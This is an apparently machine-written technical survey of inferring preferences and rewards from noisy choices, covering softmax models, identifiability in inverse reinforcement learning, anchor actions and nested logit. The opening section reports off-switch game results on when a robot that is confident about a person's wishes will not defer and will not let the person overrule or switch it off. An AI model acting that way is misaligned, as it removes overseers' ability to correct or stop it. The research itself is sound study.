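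$$\Delta = \kappa^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |m| \Pr(\text{the person overrules the best guess}),$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action and $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly it rises with $U$. The last term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random, and the first is what it gains because the person tends to overrule it when it is wrong.

For the softmax rule, waiting is better exactly when

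$$\kappa^2 > 2\,|m|\,\sigma.$$

For any $x > 0$, the person is $e^{x/\sigma}$ times as likely to block an action worth $-x$ as one worth $x$. If $m$ is positive, the robot thinks the action is less likely to be worth $-x$ than $x$, by a factor of $e^{2mx/\kappa^2}$. These factors are equal when $\kappa^2 = 2m\sigma$, and the expected gains and losses from blocking then cancel for every $x$. With $m = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the robot should wait only if $\kappa$ is more than 2, which is when it thinks the action has at least a 16% chance of being harmful.

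Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool as an example of a robot that should not offer an off switch. The car is fairly sure of what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge. Designers could make a robot defer more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, however, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

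*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too sure of what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this analysis models an irrational person as someone who picks the worse option, which few people do. They instead use a random-utility model with normal shocks, in which the robot learns about the person from earlier choices. They prove that a robot with no uncertainty about the person's utility should never defer to a noisy person. In 1,000 simulated cases with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. If there is also a penalty for asking, a robot with no uncertainty should not defer even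 to a perfect chooser.

These results depend on counting the shocks as errors. Benavoli and colleagues let the shocks affect the person's decision but leave them out of the payoff. If the shocks are reasons, they belong in the payoff, and the conclusion reverses. A robot that knows the average utilities exactly but cannot see today's shocks should then let the commuter choose, because waiting is worth 2.127 and acting is worth 2. A robot could therefore be right about a person's average preferences and about how often the person's choices depart from them, and still be wrong to overrule the person. Uncertainty about $U$ does not prevent this error, because the robot also needs to be uncertain about whether the shocks are reasons or mistakes.

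### What evidence could separate the accounts

Without a further assumption, an observer cannot use a person's choices to separate what they want from how well they choose. Experimenters can add such assumptions by controlling when people choose, how long they have and what is at stake.

Repeating a question immediately should separate a reason from a careless slip. A commuter with a parcel to collect will give the same answer a minute later, while someone who pressed the wrong button probably won't. But someone who misjudged the options or didn't look closely may repeat the error. Repeating the question much later is less useful, because the person's reasons may have changed. Luce and others recommended spacing repetitions widely and keeping people unaware of them, so that each answer would be an independent draw. Wide spacing suits an observer who wants to measure choice probabilities,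 but it hides where the variation comes from.

Time pressure lowers the threshold in the drift diffusion model. If the threshold halves, $\sigma$ doubles and the train's share falls from 88% to 73%. A reason that the commuter already has in mind should affect the choice just as much in a hurry. The test can mislead, though, because a rushed commuter may forget the parcel, and the extra variation would then come from a good reason that the commuter failed to use.

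Raising the stakes is a weaker way to tell reasons from mistakes than it seems. Making the utility gap ten times larger would almost eliminate mistakes of a fixed size, but it would also outweigh a reason of fixed size, such as the parcel. If choices still vary when the stakes are higher, that suggests a cause that grows with the stakes, such as a changing attitude to risk or a wish to hedge.

Experimenters can also ask people to reconsider a choice. People should want to change it if it was a mistake, but not if they had a reason for it. Asking works best soon after the choice, because by evening the commuter may have forgotten the reason or learned something new about the traffic.

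### Asking the same question three times

Agranov and Ortoleva asked people to choose between lotteries that paid different amounts depending on the roll of a four-sided die. Each question appeared three times. The repetitions were far apart and unannounced in one part of the experiment, but in another they came in a row and the instructions said so. Only one randomly selected round counted for payment, so a person who chose lottery A twice and lottery B once had in effect chosen a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B.

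When the same question was repeated far apart, 90% of people gave different answers at least once, and 71% did so even when the repetitions came in a row. On some questions people could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. In a questionnaire afterwards, nearly everyone who had varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row reported doing so, and 79% said they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

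Someone who acts on a known reason would not pay for a coin flip, so these results are hard to explain if every shock is a reason. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomising was the main cause of the varied answers. 61% of people varied their answers both when a question was repeated in a row and when the repeats were far apart. Only 23% varied them just when the repeats were far apart, which is the pattern expected if tastes or errors changed slowly. This inference assumes that a person's utility stays fixed during three consecutive questions. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random-utility model with a new shock for every question, even an identical one, would also fit their data. Observers usually apply the softmax rule this way, but it is hard to say what circumstance could change between two identical questions on a screen.

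The pattern of variation also creates a problem for the softmax rule. People varied their answers almost only on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, but these were not always the questions where the expected utilities were closest. The difference in expected utility was a poor predictor of who would vary their answers or when. An observer who used the softmax rule to infer strengths of preference from these choice frequencies would often be wrong.

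Agranov and Ortoleva also repeated one question with ten times the stakes, and half of the people still varied their answers when asked several times in a row, about as many as before. Suppose everyone had the same utilities and made independent softmax mistakes of a fixed size. The utility gap between the lotteries would have to be about $1.3\,\sigma$ for half of them to vary at the original stakes. If utility rises in proportion to money, the gap would be ten times as large at the higher stakes, and only about six people in a million would vary. People who were almost exactly indifferent would still vary, but it would be surprising if half the group were that close to indifferent. In separate experiments with ordinary stakes, 34% varied their answers about money at different dates and 42% varied their answers about how to divide money between participants.

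Later work supports some of this. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the persistent variation and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load could explain it. People randomised more when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the most extreme outcomes, conflicted. The survey *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports evidence of a desire to randomise in choices about risk, time, other people and strategic games, and that people who show it in one of these tend to show it in others.

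Randomising may not be good for the people who do it. Mixing two lotteries cannot raise expected utility above that of the better one, and a person who wants to diversify may not have noticed that only one round pays. Ariel Rubinstein found in 2002 that people sometimes diversify their answers even when this is certain to leave them with a worse option. Agranov and Ortoleva saw no such plainly inferior choices in their experiment. Outside the laboratory, Nadja Dwenger and colleagues studied German university applicants who had to submit several rankings of universities at once, knowing that only one would matter. A significant fraction submitted rankings that contradicted each other, with no strategic reason. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that some people prefer not to be responsible for the decision. If so, an assistant that always insisted on a clear answer would make those people worse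 off.

### Letting people correct themselves

The statistician Leonard Savage made choices between gambles that violated his own theory of rational choice. When he noticed, he changed one of the choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck turned this into an experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They define a violation of a rule as a mistake if the person would not maintain the violation after understanding both the rule and the choices.

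In one experiment, participants first learned six rules of consistent choice, explained with coloured circles. One rule, transitivity, was to choose A over C if you choose A over B and B over C. Another, called consistency, was to give the same answer whenever the same question comes up. Participants could let a rule make a relevant choice for them, for real money, or make the choice themselves. They then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw where their choices conflicted with rules they had accepted, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do some of both or leave the conflict alone.

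About 85% of people wanted a given rule to choose for them. Only about 10% accepted reversed versions, such as choosing C over A in the transitivity example, so people were not simply agreeing with whatever the experimenters offered. But those who wanted a rule broke it about as often as those who did not want it. Across all six rules, people changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of the conflicts and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third of the conflicts, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

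This is good evidence that people regard many of their inconsistent choices as mistakes, though the 47% pools all the rules and is not an error rate for repeated choices. The conflicts that people left alone are hard to classify because they might reflect indifference, fatigue or a belief that the rule is right in general but wrong for that question. Nielsen and Rehbeck decline to conclude that such violations are always mistakes, and note that their experiment cannot identify a preference for randomising.

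Reconsideration may also change what people want. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have tried to tell mistaken violations from intended ones, and that all of them involve some "education" or "preaching". In a shorter online experiment on one of the rules, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to revise their choices to fit the rule. Such people may make more mistakes and be glad to fix them, or they may be more easily persuaded by a rule that someone has just explained. People who revised to fit the rule did so very quickly, perhaps because they saw the error at once or because they gave it little thought.

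## Which rewards fit the same behaviour equally well

Suppose the observer knows the discount factor and the transitions, and correctly assumes that the shocks are independent Gumbel variables with mean zero and $\sigma = 1$ and that the demonstrator plans for them. Suppose also that the log is long enough to give every choice probability exactly. The observer still can't work out the reward, because many rewards produce the same choice probabilities. Econometricians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data would determine it, and *partially identified* if unlimited data would only narrow it down.

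With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the observed choices supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state. Rust's model has 90 mileage bands and two actions, and therefore 180 rewards, but Zurcher's choices supply only 90 replacement probabilities.

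The log-odds compare actions within a state, but they do not show how much better one state is than another. The demonstrator reveals this difference only by taking actions that lead to different states, and those actions have unknown rewards of their own.

### Potential shaping

The formula for the average shock to a chosen action gave $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ and rearranging gives

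$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The observer knows everything on the right side of the formula except $V$, and Cao and colleagues prove that any function $v$ can take its place. Putting $v$ into the formula defines a reward for which each action's value, $r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$, equals $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The log-sum of these values is $v(s)$, because the probabilities add up to 1, so $v$ solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward. That equation has only one solution, so the softmax rule gives back exactly the observed $\pi$. Every choice of $v$ therefore produces a reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly, and no other rewards fit.

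Any two rewards in this family differ by a term of the form

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$, the *potential*, is any function of the state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this change of reward, called *potential shaping*, in 1999. It works like a deposit. The demonstrator receives $\Phi(s')$ for arriving in a state and pays it back on leaving. Over an endless sequence of steps the payments cancel, apart from $-\Phi(s_0)$ for the starting state, which is the same whatever the demonstrator does. Potential shaping therefore cannot affect a choice. It leaves the Boltzmann-rational model's choices unchanged too, since it lowers the hard values of all actions in a state by the same amount.

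### A reward that fits any log

Setting $v = 0$ gives the simplest reward in the family, $r = \sigma \log \pi$. An observer can compute it from the choice frequencies alone, and it would fit even choices made at random. Under this reward every state has the same soft value, so the demonstrator has no reason to prefer reaching one state over another.

The worn machine with two periods of use left shows what can go wrong. Its owner replaces it with probability 0.637 in the first period. In the last period the probability is 0.269 for a worn machine and 0.047 for a new one. Suppose the observer allows the payoffs to differ between periods. All three of these rewards then produce exactly those probabilities:

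| | True reward | $\log \pi$ | Keeping assumed to pay 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period, worn: keep | −2 | −1.01 | 0 |
| First period, worn: replace | −3 | −0.45 | 0.80 |
| Last period, worn: keep | −2 | −0.31 | 0 |
| Last period, worn: replace | −3 | −1.31 | −1 |
| Last period, new: keep | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Last period, new: replace | −3 | −3.05 | −3 |

Now suppose the supplier starts delivering replacements that are already worn. Replacing the machine no longer improves the future, so the owner compares only the immediate payoffs, −3 and −2, and replaces with probability 0.269. The $\log \pi$ reward still predicts 0.637, because its payoff for replacing includes the benefit of owning a new machine even when the replacement is worn.

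This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping never changes the optimal policy in any environment, because their extra payment depends on the state the agent actually reaches. A worn delivery would therefore earn the payment for a worn machine. An observer who has only seen new machines delivered can't tell whether a payment is for replacing the machine or for the arrival of a new one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let rewards depend on the next state as well, and find that this reveals ambiguity that earlier analyses missed.

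In this example, an observer who knew that the payoffs were the same in both periods could rule out the two false rewards. Nothing follows the last period, so the log-odds there give the true difference of −1. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can identify the reward up to a constant if the final date is known, the rewards do not change, the demonstrator can reach every state, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied futures. But Rust's model of Zurcher has no final date, and in such a problem assuming unchanging rewards removes none of the $n$ unknowns.

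### Anchor actions

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what an observer must assume to infer a unique set of rewards from choices. Their model has two periods and allows different payoffs in each. If the observer fixes the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor, and both the current reward and the next-period value of one reference action in every state, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data. If the observer changes any of these assumptions, a different set of rewards fits just as well, so the observer can never tell from the choices alone that the assumptions were wrong. Kang and colleagues say that Cao and colleagues later rediscovered this condition for inverse reinforcement learning.

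In an ongoing problem, it is enough to know the reward of one anchor action $a_0$ in every state. The formula for the family then becomes

$$v(s) = r(s,a_0) - \sigma \log \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a_0)\,v(s').$$

This gives one linear equation for each state, and together the equations have a single solution. The observer solves them for $v$ and computes all the other rewards from it.

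Van der Laan and colleagues show that an observer can pick out one reward by knowing the average reward of some reference policy in every state, without knowing the reward of any single action. That average might come from a trial in which a company picked actions at random and recorded the payoffs. The same method works for a policy known to earn zero on average. An observer with no such evidence can still assume that the rewards in each state average zero, which picks out one reward but gives no reason to think it is the true one.

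In the worn-machine example, the anchor was the assumption that replacement costs the same for any machine. An observer might instead treat keeping the machine as "doing nothing" and set its reward to 0 in both conditions. This would only set the zero point in a single choice, but here it falsely implies that worn and new machines are equally good to keep, which gives the last column of the table above. The observer would conclude that replacing a worn machine in the first period pays 0.8 more than keeping it, when it really pays 1 less. The error of 1.8 is the true difference of 2 between the rewards for keeping a new machine and keeping a worn one, discounted by one period.

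Without an anchor, Magnac and Thesmar can still identify the difference in value between some sequences of actions. For example, under all three rewards in the table, keeping the machine now and replacing it next period is better by 1 than replacing it in both periods. This equals the difference in immediate reward between keeping and replacing now only if replacing a worn machine next period costs the same as replacing a new one, which is the anchor assumption again.

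### Predictions that need no anchor

An observer often wants a prediction about changed circumstances, or *counterfactual*, more than the reward itself. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that a counterfactual can be identified when the reward is not, and give a general way to check. The machine example has cases of both kinds. The table gives the predicted probability of replacement in the first period:

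| Change | True reward | $\log \pi$ | Keeping assumed to pay 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Subsidy of 1 for replacing, in both periods | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| No replacement allowed in the last period | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Replacements arrive worn | 27% | 64% | 69% |
| Replacement costs 20% more, in both periods | 51% | 62% | 68% |

A subsidy adds the same amount to all three rewards, so they still differ only by potential shaping and still predict the same behaviour. Removing an option doesn't affect the shaping of the remaining options. A worn delivery changes the transitions, so shaping that cancelled under the old transitions no longer cancels. A percentage change also fails, because it scales up the arbitrary part of the reward too. In the last column, replacement has a positive reward in the first period, so "20% more" makes it more attractive.

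The subsidy in the table is $1\sigma$, so to predict the effect of a subsidy paid in pounds, the observer would also need to know how many pounds $\sigma$ is worth.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove a similar result for comparing policies. With the original transitions and discount factor, shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so any reward in the family gives the correct difference between two policies. Keeping the machine in both periods is worth 1.9 more than replacing it in both, under both the true reward and $\log \pi$. This no longer holds if the observer evaluates the policies with a different discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the true difference is 1.5, but $\log \pi$ gives 0.81. An adviser who thought the owner should care less about the future could not use $\log \pi$ to calculate what the owner would gain.

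Economists often call an anchor a normalisation "without loss of generality", meaning a harmless choice of zero. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) objects to this when the prediction changes with the anchor. It proves that such a prediction is not identified for at least some true values of the parameters, and it calls reporting a single number for it ill-posed. Outside evidence can still justify an anchor. For example, a price list showing that replacement costs the same for every machine would support the 27% in the table. A convention of setting "doing nothing" to zero is not evidence of this kind, so it wouldn't support the 69%.

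If the evidence for an anchor is weak, the observer can report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues take this approach in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* because choice data alone determine only a narrow set of counterfactuals. Suppose the observer knows only that the supplier gives a trade-in discount for new machines, worth between 0 and 0.5. Replacing a worn machine in the first period then has a reward between 1 and 1.45 lower than keeping it, and the predicted probability of replacement with worn deliveries is between 19% and 27%. This rules out both false rewards.

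Fewer predictions are safe when demonstrators compete with each other. Each firm in a market has to plan around its rivals' behaviour, much as the machine's owner has to plan around wear. A subsidy changes that behaviour, so it also changes the transitions each firm faces. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports a result of Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues that even the effect of adding a known amount to payoffs is not identified in such games.

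### An estimator that uses an anchor

Kang and colleagues use the anchor in a method for problems with too many states to list. They train a neural network to represent $Q$, aiming to make the recorded choices likely and to satisfy the soft Bellman equation. The recorded choices determine the differences in $Q$ between actions in each state. The Bellman equation and the anchor action's known reward then determine the level of $Q$ in each state, which supplies the $n$ missing numbers.

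The method learns from recorded next states without a separate model of the transitions. It must correct for chance, because the squared error in the Bellman equation is large when the next state is hard to predict, even if $Q$ is right. Kang and colleagues make this correction with a second optimisation inside the first. They prove that training converges to the correct $Q$, apart from sampling error that halves when the log becomes four times as long.

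They tested the method on simulated versions of Rust's bus problem, including one with very many states, and report that it matched or beat existing methods. It is most useful on the larger version, where many standard algorithms are infeasible because they must estimate transition probabilities. These tests are evidence that the method finds the right reward when the anchor is right. They provide little evidence about how well it works on real data, where a wrong anchor would fit the choices equally well.

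Some counterfactuals can be predicted without the anchor assumption. In the table above, $\log \pi$ correctly predicts the effects of both the subsidy and the ban on late replacement. Kang and colleagues, who call the assumption strong, therefore go too far when they argue that without it "counterfactual analysis is impossible". The anchor is needed for predictions about new transitions, which are a common reason for wanting a reward.

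### More than one environment

An observer can do without an anchor by watching people with the same reward in two different environments. Write $\tilde\pi$, $\tilde p$, $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde v$ for the policy, transitions, discount factor and soft values in the second one. The reward is the same in both, so

$$\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') = \sigma \log \tilde\pi(a \mid s) + \tilde v(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s').$$

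This gives $nk$ linear equations for $2n$ unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. Observed choices cannot identify that constant in a problem that never ends.

For the worn machine, it would help to observe a second owner with the same payoffs whose supplier delivers only worn machines. Both actions then lead to the same future, so this owner's replacement probability of 0.269 gives the difference in immediate reward, −1. With 1,000 such machines, the standard error would be about 0.07. If the second supplier delivered worn machines only 5% of the time, the owner would replace with probability 0.619 instead of 0.637. This small difference is enough in principle, but with 1,000 machines from each supplier the standard error would be about 1.8, and the observer could not tell whether replacing costs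 more than keeping. Cao and colleagues warn about this problem in general terms.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. If the observer can impose any transitions, their algorithm learns as much about the reward as is theoretically possible, and the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. If the observer is limited to a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time does nearly as well as the best possible plan. Their demonstrator acts optimally and has no shocks, so the unit of reward also remains unknown.

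The two environments can also have the same transitions and different discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which two such demonstrators are enough. But the observer has to know both discount factors, and people who differ in patience may also differ in what they want. The two machine owners may differ in what they want too, since an owner who accepts worn deliveries may mind worn machines less. Watching one owner before and after a change of supplier would be more convincing.

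### Identifying the discount factor

Researchers usually assume the discount factor as well, but changes in the environment can also help identify it. Magnac and Thesmar use an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some recorded variable affects the future without affecting current payoffs. Suppose replacement machines always arrive new in one region, but half of them arrive worn in another, and payoffs are the same in both. Owners replace worn machines 63.7% of the time in the first region and 44.5% in the second. The difference in log-odds, 0.781, equals $\gamma$ times half the extra value of having a new machine instead of a worn one next period. The Hotz–Miller inversion put that extra value at 1.735, so $\gamma = 0.9$.

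*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) repeats a caution from Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that Magnac and Thesmar's restriction applies to the difference in value between two sequences of choices, not to the immediate payoffs. Claims about immediate payoffs, such as that a machine costs the same in both regions, are usually easier to justify. In this example the two restrictions are equivalent because replacement has one price everywhere. But in general, a restriction on immediate payoffs may leave several possible discount factors.

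Rust's modest evidence that Zurcher planned ahead also depends on the assumption that running costs follow a simple curve. If Rust had allowed a separate cost for each mileage band, a model of a short-sighted Zurcher would have fitted the choices as well as a model of a patient one.

### When the shock distribution is unknown

Everything so far assumes Gumbel shocks. With normal shocks, the same observer would use the same three replacement probabilities to predict a 32% probability of replacement with worn deliveries instead of 27%, even with the correct anchor and discount factor. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that in dynamic models the assumed distribution affects both the reward the observer infers and the observer's solution to the decision problem under the new conditions.

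Choice data can't determine the distribution of the shocks if there are finitely many states. Magnac and Thesmar note that this remains true even if the reward depends on only a few parameters. If there are two actions and the shocks have the same distribution in every state, replacement still has a larger advantage in states where it is more likely. The observer can therefore rank the states by this advantage, but can only put bounds on its size.

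Under some assumptions about noise, behaviour reveals even less about the reward. *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024) compares payoff shocks with "wind", which blows the demonstrator in a random direction 30% of the time. Like the slips at the kitchen sink, these random moves carry no information about the strength of a preference. In simulations on small grids, the reward was fully identified only with payoff shocks. The simulated rewards depended on the square and not on the action, which removes much of the ambiguity in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a robot heading for a target, but not for a machine's owner, whose reward depends on whether they pay to replace it.

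In 2014 Andriy Norets and Xun Tang dropped the assumption about the shock distribution for problems with two actions and finitely many states. Applying their method to Rust's bus-engine model, they found that the assumed distribution could change the estimated payoffs considerably but often had little effect on predicted choices under new conditions. Assuming the wrong distribution may therefore be a bigger problem for inferring how much Zurcher minded running an old engine than for forecasting when he would replace it.

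## When shocks are correlated, unequal or attached to the wrong options

The softmax rule requires Gumbel-distributed shocks that are independent across options, have the same spread, are drawn anew at every choice and add to the options' values. The observer must also know which options the person was choosing from. Real choices break all of these conditions, and an observer who does not notice will mistake the effects of those violations for preferences.

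### Two buses of different colours

Under the softmax rule, the odds between train and car depend only on their own utilities, so they are the same whether or not a bus runs. This property is Luce's independence from irrelevant alternatives. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to it in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. He imagined a listener choosing between a recording of Debussy's quartet and one of Beethoven's eighth symphony, and then added a second recording of the symphony under a different conductor. Teachers now usually use buses in this example. In Bierlaire's lecture slides *Nested logit*, car and bus take equally long and only travel time affects the choice.

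Suppose a commuter is indifferent between car and bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, and the log now shows the car on 50% of mornings, a red bus on 25% and a blue bus on 25%. The softmax rule turns this into

$$\log\frac{0.50}{0.25} = 0.693,$$

so the observer concludes that the car is better than either bus by $0.693\,\sigma$. If the company withdrew the blue buses, this observer would expect the car's share to rise to two-thirds, but it would stay at one-half.

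The error comes from treating the shocks as independent. A closed road or rain at the bus stop affects both colours equally, but the softmax rule draws a separate shock for each. The log-sum then gives the two buses a bonus of $\sigma \log 2$ for the extra choice. The second colour doesn't benefit the commuter, so the observer has to lower the utility of both buses to match the recorded choices.

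*Nested logit*, which goes back to Moshe Ben-Akiva's work in 1973, repairs this by sorting similar options into groups called nests. A number $\theta$ is 1 if the shocks within a nest are independent, and approaches 0 as they become identical. The value of a nest $B$ is

$$I_B = \theta\sigma \log \sum_{j \in B} e^{u_j/(\theta\sigma)}.$$

The person picks a nest by the softmax rule with scale $\sigma$, then an option inside it by the softmax rule with the smaller scale $\theta\sigma$. For two equally good buses, the bonus for having a second one is now $\theta\sigma\log 2$. With $\sigma = 1$, every row of this table fits the commuter's log perfectly:

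| $\theta$ | Inferred advantage of the car over a bus | Predicted car share without blue buses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax) | 0.693 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 59% |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 50% |

An observer cannot determine $\theta$ from a log that covers only one menu. The observer must either see how choices change when an option is added or removed, or assume in advance which options are alike.

Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". They let normally distributed shocks be correlated across options, in a form that computers of the time could handle. This approach is more flexible than sorting options into nests.

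### Similar paths around an obstacle

Near-duplicates are hard to avoid in robotics, because a robot arm can always move along a slightly different path. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, adapted the softmax rule to this case. Their model, LESS, divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths available:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} \text{sim}(\xi, \xi')}.$$

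Here $\xi$ is a path and $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two paths' features are. If the two buses count as identical and the car as completely different, the formula halves each bus's weight. Equal utilities then give the 50–25–25 split in the commuter's log.

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea online by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same left-hand path and three similar ones on the right. Softmax predicts that 23% of this second group would go left and LESS predicts 47.5%, while 41% actually did. This differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS one. Only 37 people saw the longer menu, so the standard error is about 8 percentage points, and people may have treated the three right-hand paths as slightly more than one option.

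The number of similar paths also affects how much an observer learns from a demonstration. If many similar paths were available, the softmax rule gives the chosen one a low probability under any reward that favours it, so the observer infers too little from that choice and too much from the choice of a path with few similar alternatives. In simulations, inference with each model was more accurate when the same model had generated the demonstrations. Correcting for similarity therefore makes inference worse if people treat similar paths as separate options.

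With a real robot arm, the observer cannot list every possible path and has to sample some, so the inferred reward depends on the sample. Twelve people showed an arm how to carry a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. On the laptop task, with one demonstration, LESS gave more consistent results than softmax for 10 to 100 sampled paths, and the two did not differ for 300 or more. But when Bobu and colleagues pooled all twelve demonstrations, softmax was more consistent. They suggest that demonstrations in sparse regions dominated the softmax result, and they do not know which model was more accurate there.

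### Options the person did not consider

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

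Suppose the shopper prefers the cheap packet by $1\sigma$ and buys it 73% of the time when they see it, but they see it on only 30% of trips. Its overall share is 22%, so an observer using the softmax rule would infer that the shopper prefers the flashy packet by $1.27\,\sigma$. That inference has the wrong sign, and observing more trips would make the observer more confident in it. Moving the cheap packet to eye level would reveal the error, because its share would rise to 73%.

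Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best demonstration from one list of paths, and a robot inferred the reward as if the person had chosen from another. The researchers measured regret, the amount of true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right list. Negative regret means the error helped.

| Person's list and robot's list | Was the best path on the person's list? | Mean regret |
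|---|---|---|
| Robot's list is missing some of the person's paths | Yes | 0.04 |
| Robot's list has extra paths | Yes | −0.04 |
| Each has paths the other lacks | Yes | −0.001 |
| Robot's list has extra paths | No | 0.228 |
| Each has paths the other lacks | No | 2.059 |

The first two rows cancel exactly, as Freedman and colleagues prove they must. The person would choose the same path from either list, so swapping the lists turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. If both orders are equally likely, the average regret is zero. An error can help by making the robot more confident in a conclusion that happens to be right.

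In the last row, the person's choice can be the worst path on the robot's list. One simulated person could choose between only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other path on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava. The mean regret of 2.059 comes from 24 runs and depends on a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. The median regret was zero in every row, so many errors did not change what the robot did.

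Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options when in doubt, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. This would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot's list was already too long. In another of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that the person had also rejected a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That extra path led to a regret of 0.666. A record of what the person could see and do is the best protection against errors in the list.

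### Unequal noise

As with the commuter and the colleague, an observer can mistake noisier choices for weaker preferences, even in a single person. Suppose a traveller values the train over the coach by 1, whether they book at home with plenty of time or on a station concourse with a minute to spare. At home $\sigma$ is 0.5, so the log-odds are 2 and the traveller takes the train 88% of the time. On the concourse $\sigma$ is 2, so the log-odds are 0.5 and the traveller takes the train 62% of the time. An observer who sets $\sigma = 1$ in both places will conclude that the traveller's preference for the train is four times as strong when booking at home.

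Prices can correct this. If a pound is worth 0.5 units of utility, each pound on the train fare lowers the log-odds by 1 at home and by 0.25 on the concourse. Dividing the train's advantage in log-odds by the effect of a pound gives £2 in both places. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test based on the same idea. The observer estimates the weights on price, travel time and so on separately in each setting, then checks whether one set is a constant multiple of the other. If it is, a difference in noise is enough to explain the data. If the weight on travel time has grown more than the rest, the hurried traveller probably also cares more about time.

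Reward models for language models usually use the same scale for all prompts. Suppose a correct answer is better than an incorrect one by the same amount on two prompts, but people find answers to the first easy to check and answers to the second hard. With the same values of $\sigma$ as above, the reward model would learn a gap of 2 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second. Developers who used these scores would give more reward to improvements that are easy to check than to equally valuable ones that are hard to check.

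The noise can also differ between options on the same menu. Suppose two train services and a car are equally good on average, but the car varies a lot and the trains hardly vary. The car is the best option on about half of mornings and the worst on the other half, so it gets about 50% of the choices and each train gets about 25%. These are the same shares as in the two-bus example, so fitting the softmax rule again gives a preference of 0.693 for the car. Models with a separate scale for each option avoid this error, but the observer needs more varied menus to estimate the extra scales.

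In a sequence of decisions, unequal noise also affects earlier choices. Suppose two rooms each have two doors worth 0, and $\sigma$ is 0.5 in the first room and 2 in the second. The soft values are $0.5\log 2 = 0.35$ and $2\log 2 = 1.39$. A person who anticipates the shocks will favour the second room because the shocks to its doors vary more. An observer who assumes that $\sigma$ is the same in both rooms will infer that the person likes the second room itself more, by about 1.04.

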